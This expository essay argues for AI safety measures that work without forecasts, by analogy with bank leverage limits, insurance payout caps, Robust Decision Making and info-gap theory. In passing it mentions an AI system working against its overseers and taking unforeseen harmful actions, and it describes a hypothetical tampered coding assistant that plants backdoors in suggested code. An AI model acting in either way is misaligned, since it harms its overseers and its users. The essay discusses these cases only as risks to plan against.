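# AI Safety Measures That Do Not Depend on a Forecast: The Analogy with Leverage Limits

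## What it means for a safety measure to work whatever happens

AI safety measures are the rules, practices and investments that people adopt to keep artificial intelligence from doing serious harm. They are often based on a forecast. Researchers or officials expect a particular danger, such as a chatbot teaching a terrorist to make a nerve agent, and design a test or a ban to stop it. If the danger comes from a different source, the measure may do nothing.

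Bank regulators limit a bank's leverage, which is its assets divided by its owners' capital. A bank with low leverage can absorb a loss of a given size whether the cause is a property crash, a large fraud or an event nobody had thought of, so regulators can set the limit without knowing what will go wrong. Some recent writing on AI governance argues for the same independence from forecasts. *Governing frontier general-purpose AI in the public sector* (2026) concludes that robust public governance of advanced AI cannot depend on one forecast of technical progress through 2030. *The coordination gap in frontier AI safety policies* (2026) treats robustness as a matter of whether policies and institutions go on working when the assumptions behind them fail. But "go on working" is ambiguous. It could mean that a measure always helps, or only that it stops one kind of loss from growing past a fixed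 size.

Tokson (2024), in *Uncertainty, Catastrophic Risk, and AI Regulation*, imagines a US agency whose scientists report that a new technology could do enormous harm to civilians. They cannot put a precise number on the danger, but most researchers in the field think the technology is likely to be remarkably dangerous. The agency must either regulate now or wait. Tokson, a law professor, thinks it should regulate, and adds that the danger from AI is easier to quantify than sceptics claim. An analyst can break human extinction by AI into steps (someone builds a system far more capable than people, its goals conflict with human ones, a displaced species dies out), estimate the probability of each step from past cases, and multiply the probabilities.

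That method gives a number for one chain of events, but not for harms that arise in ways no one has written down. In a slightly harder and more realistic case, the scientists can name several things that might go wrong but are sure their list is incomplete, and the agency must still decide this year.

### Three kinds of not knowing

In *Risk, Uncertainty, and Profit* (1921), the economist Frank Knight reserved "risk" for cases in which people know how outcomes are distributed across a group of similar instances, either by calculation or from past records. An insurer of ten thousand houses faces risk because it knows roughly how many will burn, even though it doesn't know which ones. Knight used "uncertainty" for cases in which nobody has such knowledge, usually because the situation is so distinctive that there are no similar ones to count.

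Later writers narrowed the term. The legal scholar Cass Sunstein, in *Knightian Uncertainty in the Regulatory Context*, uses "Knightian uncertainty" for situations in which people can identify the possible outcomes but cannot assign probabilities to them. The standard illustration is Daniel Ellsberg's urn, which appears in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Normative Theories of Rational Choice*. The urn holds 90 balls, of which 30 are red and the other 60 are black and yellow in unknown proportion. Most people would rather win $100 if a red ball is drawn than if a black one is, but most would also rather win $100 on "black or yellow" than on "red or yellow". No single set of probabilities fits both preferences, because the first makes sense only if red is likelier than black, and the second only if black is likelier than red. People seem to be avoiding bets whose odds they don't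 know.

A related term, deep uncertainty, is common in climate economics. *Modeling Uncertainty in Integrated Assessment Models* (2025) uses it for situations in which policymakers cannot settle on one probability distribution across models, scenarios or parameter values. The term is also used more widely for cases where experts disagree about the probabilities or about which model of the world is right.

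Some economists have denied that any of this differs from ordinary risk. Milton Friedman held that we may treat people as if they assigned a numerical probability to every conceivable event, because their choices reveal one. Sunstein replies that a probability inferred from someone's choices need not be worth acting on, and borrows an example from the philosopher Jon Elster. A political scientist could be persuaded to state the probability that Norway will be a democracy in the year 3000, but the answer would be a poor basis for planning. Sunstein concedes that pure uncertainty is rare in regulation. Officials can often say, for instance, that the chance of a catastrophe is between 1 and 5 percent, and sometimes that is enough to act on.

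Friedman's formula, however, covers only conceivable outcomes. The agency faces an unknown outcome space, in which nobody can list all the possible outcomes and so nobody can assign probabilities to all of them. Knight gave this possibility one sentence, on occurrences so revolutionary and unexpected that they hardly count as errors of judgment. An example from the philosopher Adam Elga illustrates the problem. A stranger pulls a tube of toothpaste out of a bag, then a live jellyfish, then a travel-sized tube of toothpaste. What is the probability that the next item is toothpaste? Elga used the example to make a point about imprecise probabilities, but it also fits here because nobody could list everything else that might be in the bag.

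### Why a probability needs an event that someone can describe

In *Dark Speculation*, Carpenter, Ezell and colleagues (2025) argue that advanced AI puts risk analysts in this position. They sort catastrophic events into those that people have observed, those that people have imagined but that have not happened, and those that nobody has yet imagined, which they label *solus Deus scit*, "God alone knows". An event moves from the third group to the second when somebody thinks of it, and from the second to the first when it happens, but never back.

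It is hard to assign probabilities to events nobody has imagined, for a more fundamental reason than missing data. An analyst can add up the probabilities of several events only if someone can describe the events and they do not overlap. If a list includes both "the power grid fails" and "an AI system attacks the power grid", adding their probabilities counts some disasters twice. If an event has no description, nobody can check whether it overlaps with the others, or even whether it has happened.

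Adding a catch-all entry, "something else", and giving it 5 percent does little to help an analyst decide. It may be legitimate as mathematics, since Carpenter and colleagues acknowledge that not every school of probability accepts the strict requirement. But in the simple insurance model they use, the expected yearly loss from one type of catastrophe is λ × ξ, where λ is the average number of such events per year and ξ is the average loss from each. There is no basis for estimating ξ for a catastrophe that nobody has described, so the analyst cannot use the 5 percent to calculate an expected loss.

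Drug regulators are better placed because, although they may not know how often a new drug will damage the liver, they know what liver damage is, how to test for it and roughly how much harm it does. According to Carpenter and colleagues, medicine took over a century to develop the vocabulary, diagnostic tools and reporting systems needed to count drug harms.

For AI, they propose that one team write detailed catastrophe scenarios and a separate group of insurance underwriters estimate the probability and loss for each. US terrorism-insurance rules already require something similar, making insurers estimate their losses from an imagined car bomb that scatters radioactive caesium over Atlanta. Each round adds events that nobody had previously imagined, along with estimates of their probability and loss. This corrects the underestimate of risk that analysts make when they look mainly at past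 disasters.

The list is never complete, because Carpenter and colleagues say it is impossible to anticipate every path to extreme harm. Their process cannot estimate the risk from paths that nobody has imagined. They add that an AI system working against its overseers may be more likely to take harmful actions that humans have not imagined, because nobody is watching for them.

Howell (2024), in *Regulating Artificial Intelligence in a World of Uncertainty*, argues that regulation based on risk management cannot prevent harm from outcomes that nobody can know beforehand, and that some harm is inevitable while society learns. Howell would therefore focus on redress and insurance. The argument about prevention holds for rules that block specific outcomes identified in advance, but a leverage limit can prevent a bank failure without anyone identifying what would have caused it. Redress also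 works only if the loss is small enough for somebody to pay.

### Four claims that "robust" can make

If someone proposes an AI safety measure similar to a leverage limit and calls it robust, they could be making any of at least four claims, ranging from very strong to rather modest.

In the strongest sense, a safety measure works whatever happens if it beats doing nothing in every scenario, where a scenario is one description of how AI development and its consequences could go. For example, a household that gets the same electricity from the same supplier at a lower price is better off in both a mild winter and a harsh one. Decision theorists use a slightly weaker notion, dominance, which means that an option does at least as well as the alternative in every scenario and better in at least one.

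Neither version needs any probabilities. Sunstein describes a rule, for example on cybersecurity, that costs $100 million and brings benefits of between $150 million and $5 billion. The net benefit is at least $50 million anywhere in that range, so the regulator can go ahead without knowing the odds. But this holds only if the range is complete. If the rule could also do damage that nobody counted, the net benefit is no longer guaranteed, and nobody can rule out such damage when the full set of possible outcomes is unknown.

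A more cautious advocate will say that the measure is better in expectation under every reasonable probability distribution. Seat belts are like this: a belt may trap the driver in a rare kind of crash, but on any sensible estimate of how rare, the driver should wear it. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Decision Theory* (2015) describes the formal version. A person's beliefs become a set of probability functions instead of a single one, and the person rejects an option if some alternative has at least as high an expected value under all of them and a higher one under at least one. (The full definition also allows for several ways of valuing the outcomes.)

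Suppose a measure gains 10 units if a certain danger is real and loses 1 unit if it is not. If p is the probability that the danger is real, the expected gain is 10p − (1 − p), which is positive whenever p is above 1/11, or about 9 percent. Two experts who put the danger at 20 percent and 80 percent should both support the measure despite their large disagreement, but an expert who puts it at 5 percent should oppose it. Whether the measure is robust therefore depends on whether 5 percent is a reasonable estimate, which this calculation cannot determine.

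Planners who test a measure against many scenarios usually claim only that it is acceptable in most of them. A medium-weight coat, for example, will do for most of the weather on a trip but fail in a blizzard. *The coordination gap in frontier AI safety policies* recommends a method of this kind, Robust Decision Making, in which analysts test a strategy against hundreds of plausible futures to find where it fails. The planners' claim means little unless they state what counts as acceptable and which scenarios they tested. Passing in 90 percent of scenarios also doesn't mean a 90 percent chance of success, because the scenarios may not be equally likely.

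The most modest claim is that the measure limits the worst loss of one kind to a known amount. A gambler who takes £50 to the casino and leaves the bank card at home cannot lose more than £50 at the tables, whatever the game. This claim comes closest to describing a leverage limit, which fixes in advance how far a bank's assets can fall before its owners' capital is gone.

The strongest claim implies the next, because a measure that beats doing nothing in every scenario also beats it in expectation, whatever probabilities one assigns to the scenarios. The remaining claims are ranked by ambition rather than by implication. For example, a measure might improve on doing nothing under every probability distribution and still leave most scenarios unacceptable, because doing nothing was so bad.

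A ceiling on losses does not require a list of scenarios, just as the gambler needs no list of ways to lose. This matters a great deal to an agency whose list is incomplete. The stronger claims, about every scenario, every distribution or most scenarios, all require someone to have described the scenarios. Tokson's argument for regulating AI also depends on knowing the scenarios, because it relies on the maximin rule, under which a regulator picks the option whose worst outcome is least bad. A regulator cannot compare worst outcomes if the worst may be something nobody has imagined. A ceiling sets the worst case in advance, at least for the kind of loss it covers.

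A ceiling on losses that holds whatever happens may still not be worth imposing. The £50 limit doesn't show whether the gambler's evening is a good idea, and it doesn't cover the risks of the drive home. Sunstein argues against maximin more generally that a society could spend so much on eliminating possible catastrophes of unknown probability that it has nothing left for extremely bad hazards with a 90 percent chance of occurring.

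Much of the dispute over robust measures in AI safety arises because people have different claims in mind when they call a measure robust. Suppose a company lets an AI agent, a system that carries out tasks on its own, buy supplies with a payment card that has a $500 limit. An engineer calls the limit robust because the company cannot lose more than $500 through that card, whether the agent misreads an invoice, falls for a scam or does something nobody has a name for. A colleague says the limit is not robust at all, because one day the agent will need $600 to keep the servers running. Both are right. The colleague has shown that the limit is sometimes worse than no limit, which the engineer never denied, but the engineer still has to argue that the limit is worth having.

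Four kinds of measure might play the part that leverage limits play in banking. Caps on exposure restrict how much damage an AI system could do if it failed, given its abilities, access and reach; the card limit is a small example. Buffers are reserves or safety margins that a developer must hold in advance to absorb errors nobody predicted. Reversibility is the ability to undo a decision later without unacceptable losses, for example by withdrawing an AI model after its release. Slack is the gap, in time or capacity, between what a system could do now and what its developer or a regulator allows it to do.

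## How a leverage limit protects a bank without a forecast

Suppose a bank owns £100 billion of loans and bonds. Its owners supplied £3 billion of the money, and the bank borrowed the other £97 billion from depositors and other lenders. Its leverage is 100 divided by 3, or about 33. If the loans and bonds lose 3 percent of their value, the owners' £3 billion is gone, and any further loss falls on its lenders. A second bank with the same assets but £10 billion from its owners has leverage of 10 and can survive any fall smaller than 10 percent.

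A bank with leverage L loses all its capital if its assets fall in value by 1/L. This formula doesn't depend on how likely the fall is or what causes it. A regulator who holds L at 10 knows that a 7 percent fall will leave the bank solvent. The limit also restricts how much other people can lose, because it restricts how much the bank can borrow. With £3 billion of capital, a bank can borrow £96 billion if the regulator allows leverage of 33, but only £27 billion if the regulator allows 10.

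The regulator still has to decide how large a loss a bank should be able to survive.

Leverage multiplies gains as well as losses, as the table shows for the two banks.

| Change in the value of the assets | Owners' return at leverage 10 | Owners' return at leverage 33 |
|---|---|---|
| +10% | +100% | +330% |
| +1% | +10% | +33% |
| −1% | −10% | −33% |
| −3% | −30% | −99% |
| −10% | −100% | −100%, and lenders lose money too |

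These figures ignore the interest that the bank pays on its borrowing. At an interest rate of 4 percent, a 10 percent rise earns the owners 64 percent at leverage of 10 and 202 percent at leverage of 33. The gap is smaller but still large, and it remains in every year when the assets earn more than the interest costs. A leverage limit protects the owners against one kind of ruin, but it fails the test of dominance because they would have done better without it in good years.

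### How one bank's losses reach other banks

A bank can be in trouble well before its capital runs out. If the bank with leverage of 33 loses £1 billion, it has £99 billion of assets and £2 billion of capital, and its leverage has jumped to almost 50. Its lenders may take fright and insist on the old figure. Unless the bank can raise new capital quickly, it must then sell assets and repay debt until it has only £67 billion of assets left. It has to sell £32 billion of assets because it lost £1 billion. The bank with leverage of 10 would have to sell only £9 billion after the same loss. (The general rule is that a bank must sell L − 1 times what it lost.)

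Sales on that scale push prices down. Other banks that own the same kinds of bonds then record losses, and some of them have to sell too. Failure also spreads more directly, because banks lend to one another. *Macroprudential Policy, Leverage, and Bailouts* (Malz, 2019) describes the economists' argument that one firm's leverage makes other firms' assets riskier, and that the firm doesn't compensate them for it. This reason for limiting leverage is called macroprudential because it concerns the stability of a whole sector rather than of one firm.

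By the same arithmetic, a bank exactly at the limit has to sell assets as soon as it takes a loss, so a rigid limit can set off the selling it was supposed to prevent. Regulators deal with this by adding a margin above the minimum capital requirement, which a bank may use up if it accepts certain restrictions. In the United States, these restrictions limit a large bank's dividends and bonuses but do not force it to sell anything. Some countries also raise capital requirements in booms and lower them in slumps.

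People disagree about how much these rules do for the whole financial system. After the 2008 crisis, officials said they now regulated the system as a whole rather than one bank at a time. In *The Macroprudential Myth*, Kress and Zhang (2024), both former Federal Reserve lawyers, argue that this was mostly a change of label. In their view, the main post-crisis rules, including the leverage rule in Basel III, the 2010 international agreement on bank capital, are larger versions of the old single-firm rules. Stress tests, in which supervisors model how a bank would fare in an imagined recession, leave out how one bank's troubles feed back into another's. Kress and Zhang think the reforms made the system safer, and that regulators should now go further with rules aimed at the connections between firms.

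Malz, a former financial risk manager, also thinks people have oversold macroprudential tools, but draws a different lesson. Many of the tools assume that regulators understand the financial system in detail and can correct specific weaknesses with predictable results. Malz doubts both assumptions, and would start by making banks hold more capital and ending the expectation of bailouts. The reasoning behind a plain leverage limit is similar, since it also starts from how little regulators know. But Kress and Zhang point out that a limit on each bank does not address the risk that banks holding the same assets will fail together. If forty banks can each survive a 5 percent loss and all of them own the same bonds, a 6 percent fall in those bonds could ruin all forty.

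### Two ways to decide how much capital is enough

Basel III requires a bank's capital to be at least 3 percent of its total exposure, which is all the assets on its balance sheet plus certain commitments that do not appear there. Regulators call this percentage the leverage ratio. It is the inverse of leverage, so a higher ratio means a safer bank. A ratio of 3 percent means leverage of about 33.

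The leverage ratio is a backstop to a more elaborate capital requirement that depends on how risky the bank's assets are. The first Basel agreement, in 1988, set a simple version of that risk-based requirement. A bank needed capital equal to 8 percent of its risk-weighted assets, and it counted a loan to a company in full but a mortgage at half its value. It therefore needed £8 of capital for a £100 company loan and £4 for a £100 mortgage.

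Critics objected that not all mortgages are equally safe, and the second agreement, in 2004, allowed banks to use their own statistical models. A bank sorts its borrowers into grades and estimates the probability that a borrower in each grade will default within a year. It then uses a formula to turn these estimates into an amount of capital that is supposed to cover its losses in 999 years out of 1,000. Haldane and Madouros (2012), in *The dog and the frisbee*, reckon that a large bank may have to estimate several thousand numbers for its ordinary lending, and several million once its trading is included. Some of the models use less than five years of data.

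The leverage ratio requires a bank to hold the same capital against £100 of US government bonds as against £100 lent to a struggling property developer, which seems absurd. Risk weights fix this by requiring more capital for riskier assets, but only if somebody can estimate the chance of default. A regulator choosing between the two must either ignore information about risk or rely on estimates that may be badly wrong.

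### Simple and complex rules in the financial crisis

Haldane and Madouros, of the Bank of England, tested whether risk-weighted capital or the leverage ratio had better predicted bank failures in the 2008 crisis. They studied about 100 banks that each had more than $100 billion of assets at the end of 2006. Of these, 37 later failed, meaning they went into resolution (an official procedure for winding up or restructuring a bank) or needed government intervention. The failed banks and the survivors had entered the crisis with similar risk-weighted capital, and the difference was not statistically significant. But the failed banks' leverage ratios were 1.2 percentage points lower on average, which is a large gap when the required minimum is 3 percent.

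The ranking reversed among about 8,500 mostly small American banks, of which 442 failed. For these banks, the risk-weighted measure was a statistically significant predictor of failure and the leverage ratio was not. Haldane and Madouros offer two explanations. One is that small banks have simpler assets, whose risks are easier to estimate. The other is that American banks already had to obey a leverage limit, and may have responded by buying riskier assets, whose extra risk the leverage ratio does not measure.

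*Taking uncertainty seriously* (Aikman, Galesic and colleagues, 2021) reports a fuller version of the large-bank study, covering 116 banks from 25 countries. Of these banks, 42 failed. Aikman and colleagues looked for the cutoff on each measure that best separated the banks that failed from those that survived. For the leverage ratio, it was 4.15 percent. Of the banks that failed, 74 percent were below this cutoff, as were 35 percent of those that survived. On a scale where a useless indicator scores 0 and a perfect one scores 0.5, the leverage ratio scored 0.20 and risk-weighted capital 0.11. The 2012 speech reported early findings from the same project, so this paper does not independently confirm them. Aikman and colleagues also chose the cutoff after seeing which banks had failed, which makes any indicator look more accurate than it is.

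Among the banks in the sample, the leverage ratio revealed the risk at UBS but missed it at Wachovia. UBS, a Swiss bank, had a leverage ratio of 1.7 percent at the end of 2006, or leverage of nearly 60. Its market-based capital ratio, which compares a bank's stock-market value with its risk-weighted assets, looked comfortable, but UBS later needed large-scale help from the Swiss authorities. Wachovia, an American bank, had a leverage ratio of 5.6 percent, well above the cutoff, but failed, partly because it had lent so much to borrowers with poor credit.

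Why would a cruder number ever do better? Aikman and colleagues explain it with a standard result from statistics:

prediction error = bias² + variance + noise

Bias is the error a method makes because it is too simple to fit the facts. Variance is the error it makes because its estimates depend on the particular sample of data used. Noise is whatever no method can predict. Treating all assets alike has a large bias but no variance, because there is nothing to estimate. A model with thousands of estimated numbers may have little bias, but its variance can be very large if those estimates come from a few calm years. More data reduces the variance, so the complex method should eventually do better. But in one study of dividing money among 25 investments, the sophisticated method needed about 250 years of monthly data to beat splitting the money equally.

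Aikman and colleagues also compared the capital rules in a simulation. They took the default rates of corporate bonds from 1920 to 2011, shuffled them in ten-year blocks to generate 100 very long artificial histories, and gave an imaginary bank a portfolio of company loans like those of the big British banks. They calculated how much capital the bank would need each year under three rules, and counted the years in which its losses exceeded its capital.

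The simulation compared three capital rules. The first was the 1988 rule, which requires a flat 8 percent for a portfolio made up only of company loans. The second used a short table of fixed weights based on credit ratings. Under both, losses on the whole portfolio never exceeded capital. The third was the model-based rule, with default probabilities estimated from the previous five years. Its designers meant losses to exceed capital in one year out of 1,000, but in the simulation this happened about ten times as often. After a few quiet years, the bad years dropped out of the data and the required capital shrank, so it was low when the next wave of defaults came.

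The model-based rule also required only about two-thirds as much capital as the simpler rules, which might explain why the simpler rules did better. Aikman and colleagues checked this by scaling down the table of fixed weights until it required the same capital on average as the model-based rule, and it still did better. For the riskiest loans, however, the model-based rule did better than the flat rule. Losses exceeded capital in about 6 percent of years under the model-based rule and 30 percent under the flat rule, but the model-based rule had required two to three times as much capital for those loans. The model-based rule also improved a great deal when it had 20 years of data, or when its estimates were subject to a simple floor.

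The simple rules did best where defaults came in rare clusters and the data covered a short period, which is also when forecasts are least trustworthy. But the simulated bank never changed its behaviour in response to the rule. Real banks do, and this causes most of the problems with leverage limits.

The level of the limit matters as much as its form. Haldane and Madouros calculated that the largest banks would have needed a leverage ratio above 7 percent to guard against failure in the crisis, more than double the Basel III minimum of 3 percent. That figure is based on a single past crisis. A regulator can tell without a forecast that a 7 percent ratio absorbs larger losses than a 3 percent one, but needs some idea of how large losses could get to judge whether 7 percent is enough.

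### Ways around the limit

When a bank is at its leverage limit, every £100 of assets requires the same amount of capital, which is £5 at a ratio of 5 percent. Suppose that after paying interest the bank earns 10p a year on £100 of government bonds and £2 on £100 of risky loans. The bonds then return 2 percent on the capital they require and the loans return 40 percent. The bank can sell the bonds and make the loans instead without breaking the limit, but doing so raises its chance of a large loss.

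The three federal bank regulators relied on this argument when they loosened the US leverage rule. In the Federal Register's *Regulatory Capital Rule* (2025), they estimate that between 2021 and 2024 the leverage rule was the tightest capital requirement 60 percent of the time, on average, for seven of the eight largest US banking groups, and 87 percent of the time for those groups' main deposit-taking banks. These banks therefore had an incentive to take more risk, but the evidence that they acted on it is weaker. The reversed result for small American banks is consistent with the argument, as is Aikman and colleagues' finding that the leverage ratio was a weaker predictor for the American banks in their sample. However, neither study observed banks swapping safe assets for risky ones.

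Risk weights have the opposite loophole. A bank that faces only a risk-weighted requirement will look for assets that the rules treat as safer than they are, and it can hold an almost unlimited amount of any asset with a weight of zero. The leverage limit and the risk-weighted requirement each close the other's loophole, so Haldane and Madouros would give them roughly equal standing.

Borrowing can also move to firms that the limit doesn't cover. The Federal Reserve's *Financial Stability Report* (2026) found that bank capital was near its historic high. It also found that leverage was near a record high at hedge funds, which are private investment funds outside the bank capital rules, and was concentrated in a few large funds. Some of that leverage supported trades in US government bonds. We would expect this pattern if bank rules had pushed risk-taking elsewhere, but it doesn't show that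 they did, because hedge funds have other reasons to borrow.

The best-documented drawback of a leverage limit is its effect on the market for US government bonds, or Treasuries. Large banks own dealers, which buy bonds from anyone who wants to sell and hold them until they find a buyer. This work is safe but has thin profit margins, so it is profitable only in large volumes, which a leverage limit makes expensive. In March 2020, as the pandemic spread, investors rushed to sell Treasuries and dealers were reluctant to buy more. Regulators responded by excluding Treasuries and deposits at the central bank from the leverage calculation for about a year.

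The Federal Register notice cites several studies of the problem. Favara, Infante and Rezende found that when banks' balance sheets suddenly grew, their dealers pulled back from Treasuries, especially at banks with less room under the leverage rule. Bräuning and Stein found that dealers under tighter constraints cut their Treasury holdings compared with other dealers, and that trading became more expensive. Those constraints included the banks' own risk limits as well as the regulators' rule, so removing the rule would not remove the whole effect. Over the previous decade, dealers' holdings stayed at about 2.5 percent of the Treasuries outside the Federal Reserve, even though that market more than doubled. The limit seems to have made dealers less willing to trade Treasuries in times of stress, without driving them out of the business.

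### The American easing of 2026

The regulators loosened the enhanced supplementary leverage ratio, a stricter American version of the Basel requirement for the largest banks. It had required a ratio of 5 percent for a whole banking group and 6 percent for the deposit-taking banks inside it. The new rule took effect on 1 April 2026, and banks could adopt it from January. According to BNP Paribas' *The US regulatory easing offers limited support to the Treasuries market* (2026), it lowers the requirement to between 3.5 and 4.25 percent for the eight groups and to at most 4 percent for their deposit-taking banks. A deposit-taking bank that held only the minimum could survive a 6 percent fall in its assets under the old rule, but at most a 4 percent fall under the new one.

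Three Federal Reserve governors explained their votes in separate documents, each titled *Statement on Enhanced Supplementary Leverage Ratio Final Rule*. Miran (2025) supported the change and would also have permanently excluded Treasuries and central bank reserves from the calculation. Cook (2025) had hoped to support a milder version but objected to the size of the capital cut at insured banks. Barr (2025) dissented, and put that cut at $219 billion, or 28 percent. For the banking groups as a whole, the reduction was only $13 billion, or 1.4 percent, because risk-weighted requirements still limited it. Barr pointed out that those requirements could fall too, and that leverage ratios are meant to stop banks from gaming the risk weights.

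Barr also predicted that the easing would do little to help the Treasury market, especially under stress. He expected banks to pay the freed capital out to shareholders or invest it in more profitable activities, leaving them with no spare capital in a crisis.

The early results are mixed. BNP Paribas, a large bank with an interest in leverage rules, found that dealers' net holdings reached 1.8 percent of federal debt in March and April 2026, the highest since 2008. Buyers were scarce in those months, during a conflict involving Iran, so the finding counts somewhat against Barr's prediction. But the Federal Reserve was also buying a large share of new short-term government debt for most of that time, so it is hard to know how much the easing contributed. The amount of Treasuries that banks hold as long-term investments barely changed. Banks did not shift towards safe assets in general either.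 In the first quarter of 2026 they expanded in most risk categories, according to Risk.net's *US banks show little risk shift after eSLR relief*. A few months of data also cannot show the downside of the easing, which will become visible only if a large bank takes a loss of between 4 and 6 percent.

### A limit written into an insurance contract

Insurers have a similar device, which in some respects works more cleanly. The reinsurer Gen Re, which insures other insurers, published a hypothetical example in August 2026. An insurer has sold 10,000 policies against cyber-attacks. Each pays out up to $2 million, and together they bring in $150 million a year in premiums. In a normal year, about 200 customers suffer a contained incident, such as ransomware on one network, at an average cost of $250,000. That adds up to $50 million, and the insurer can set its prices from its own records.

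Now suppose 4,000 of the customers write software with the same AI coding assistant, and somebody has tampered with the underlying model so that the code it suggests contains a hidden way in for attackers. The insurer has no record of anything like this, so it has no basis for estimating the probability. It can still calculate the most it would have to pay, which is 4,000 times $2 million, or $8 billion, more than fifty years of premiums.

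The insurer then rewrites the contract to pay at most $100,000 per policy for losses that arise from a shared software supplier. Its maximum loss through the coding assistant drops to 4,000 times $100,000, or $400 million, which is less than three years of premiums. The calculation uses only customer counts and amounts written in contracts, so the result is the same whether the probability of the attack is one in ten or one in a million.

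The $400 million figure depends on the insurer knowing which customers use which suppliers. If 7,000 customers rely on a component that nobody had identified as shared, the maximum loss is $700 million. But even an insurer that knows nothing about its customers' suppliers knows that it has 10,000 policies, so one such event cannot cost it more than $1 billion.

Gen Re sells reinsurance, and it gains when the insurers it covers limit their payouts. The example also shows only that the insurer is safe. If the attack does $8 billion of damage, the new clause doesn't reduce that damage but moves $7.6 billion of the bill to customers, who may be far less able to pay it. Society benefits only if the clause makes customers more careful about relying on one supplier, or if the insurer's survival is worth more than the cover customers lose.

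### Five conditions for a limit of this kind

The record of leverage limits and the insurance example suggest that a limit must meet five conditions to contain losses nobody has forecast.

1. Somebody can measure the quantity. An insurer can count its policies, and a bank's accounts give its total assets. Even total assets are less definite than they sound, since American accounting rules let banks offset some derivatives against each other, which makes their balance sheets look smaller than those of similar banks elsewhere.

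2. More of the quantity means more possible loss. This is true of borrowing, if the bank's mix of assets stays the same. It would not be true of the number of loans a bank makes, because one enormous loan can be more dangerous than a thousand small ones.

3. Capping the quantity puts a ceiling on the loss, whatever the cause. The ceiling may cover less than people assume. A leverage limit restricts what the lenders to one bank can lose, but not the damage to an economy in which many banks fail at once.

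4. The cost is tolerable. People pay it every year, in forgone profits or in a bond market that works less well, while the benefit arrives rarely and nobody can say how large it will be. A regulator can defend a cheap limit without a forecast, but an expensive one soon raises the question of how likely the disaster is.

5. The regulator can enforce the limit without moving the activity somewhere else. The $500 limit on an AI agent's payment card works only if the agent cannot get hold of a second card.

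## How to test a measure against many scenarios

Economists can judge a leverage limit partly by its record, because thousands of banks entered the 2008 crisis with different amounts of capital and hundreds of them failed. Measures against harm from advanced AI have no such record. People have to test them on made-up scenarios instead, and they need a rule for turning the results into a decision. Planners and engineers have worked on both problems for decades, mostly for water, energy and climate.

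### Running a plan through hundreds of cases

Researchers at the RAND Corporation, an American research institute, developed Robust Decision Making around the year 2000. Analysts using it start with a plan and look for the futures in which it would fail. *Making Good Decisions Without Predictions* (Lempert, Popper and colleagues, 2013) describes this as running the analysis "backward", because analysts ordinarily start with a forecast and look for the plan that suits it best. The method has four steps.

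1. Frame the choice. The people who have to decide write down their goals, the plans open to them and the facts they are unsure about.

2. Generate cases. Analysts build a computer model that calculates how a plan turns out under one set of assumptions, and run it hundreds or thousands of times with different assumptions.

3. Find the failures. The analysts search the results statistically for conditions that the failed cases share.

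4. Compare the trade-offs. The decision makers either revise the plan and go back to the first step, or decide whether a sturdier plan is worth its extra cost.

The Inland Empire Utilities Agency, a water wholesaler in a fast-growing part of Southern California, went through these steps with RAND's help. Its 2005 plan relied on 75 percent more groundwater and 600 percent more recycled water, and did not account for climate change. In 2007 RAND tested the plan in 200 cases that differed in future climate, economic conditions and how well the agency carried out the plan. The agency counted a case as a failure if the total cost, including the cost of any water shortages, was at least 20 percent above its original estimate. The plan failed in about 120 of the 200 cases.

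The analysts then looked at what the failures had in common. Only three of the model's six uncertain factors mattered, and only in combination: at least 10 percent less rain and snow, at least 3 percent less of it soaking into the region's aquifers, and climate change affecting imported water more than the agency expected. Otherwise the plan did reasonably well.

RAND next tested revised plans. In one, the agency took the same early steps, but checked every five years whether the gap between supply and demand had passed a set size, and acted if it had. This change alone cut the failures to about 30. Making every proposed improvement at once would have removed nearly all the failures but been harder to carry out. The agency chose the five-yearly checks plus some early work on recycling and on storing water from wet years, a plan that failed in 25 cases.

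Running many cases can also show how much a forecast depends on one assumption. In 2007 the US Congress was debating whether to renew a federal guarantee that compensates insurers after very large terrorist attacks. The Congressional Budget Office and the Treasury both estimated that the guarantee would cost taxpayers money, but they assumed that Congress would otherwise give nothing to uninsured property owners after an attack. Lempert and colleagues ran thousands of combinations of 17 uncertain factors and found that the two most important were the likelihood of an attack with losses above $40 billion and the share of uninsured losses that Congress would cover. At almost any share other than zero, the two agencies would have reached the opposite conclusion.

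The result is often a list of conditions under which one measure beats another, rather than a single winner. An early study by David Robalino and Robert Lempert compared a carbon tax, a subsidy for energy-saving technology, and a combination of the two across 1,611 sets of assumptions. According to *Tough enough?* (Mogensen and Thorstad, 2020), the combination could do better than the tax alone if buyers had varied preferences and either the technology brought increasing returns to scale or people learned about it by adopting it. Lempert still uses a mix of taxes and subsidies to demonstrate the method in *Supporting Climate-Related Decisions Under Uncertainty* (2025).

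Every case in these studies combines factors that somebody chose to put in the model. The Inland Empire's plan was vulnerable to climate change, but no number of runs would have revealed this if the model had left out the climate. Similarly, if an AI regulator's list of dangers is incomplete, more runs will test more combinations of the listed dangers but will not reveal the missing ones.

### The largest error a plan can survive

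Yakov Ben-Haim, an engineer at the Technion in Israel, developed a method that needs no list of scenarios. Info-gap decision theory starts from a best estimate and measures how wrong the estimate can be before the result becomes unacceptable. Ben-Haim and Demertzis (2015), in *Decision making in times of uncertainty*, apply it to banks. The analyst needs an estimate of the uncertain quantity, a scale h for the distance between the estimate and the truth, and a required result. At h = 0 the only possibility is the estimate itself. As h grows, the set of possibilities grows around it, without any upper limit. Then:

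robustness of an option = the largest h at which even the worst possibility within distance h still gives the required result

For a bank's solvency, the natural estimate of what its assets are worth is their book value, and h is the fraction by which they turn out to be worth less. A bank with leverage L has a robustness of 1/L, because a fall of that fraction in the value of its assets uses up its capital. A regulator who limits leverage to 10 therefore requires every bank to have an info-gap robustness of at least 10 percent.

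Suppose the regulator requires not just that a bank stay solvent, but that its capital still be at least 3 percent of its assets after the loss. A bank with £100 billion of assets and £10 billion of capital can now lose only about £7.2 billion, which would leave it with £2.8 billion of capital and £92.8 billion of assets. The stricter requirement reduces its robustness from 10 percent to 7.2 percent. A bank with the same assets and £3 billion of capital has no robustness by this standard.

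The best option can also depend on the required result. Suppose a share fund is forecast to earn £100 but earns £10 less for each unit of error in the forecast, while a bond fund is forecast to earn £90 and earns £5 less per unit. An investor who needs £95 should buy the share fund, which can tolerate half a unit of error, because the bond fund will not reach £95 even if the forecast is right. An investor who needs only £70 should buy the bond fund, which can tolerate four units of error, while the share fund can tolerate three. Ben-Haim and Demertzis make the same point about a bank choosing between two portfolios of loans.

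They also name financial buffers as suited to this kind of uncertainty, because buffers help with bad outcomes no matter how likely they are. In *Info-Gap Economics*, Ben-Haim (2016) uses the method to work out how large a reserve investment institutions should hold.

### Sniedovich's objection to starting from a guess

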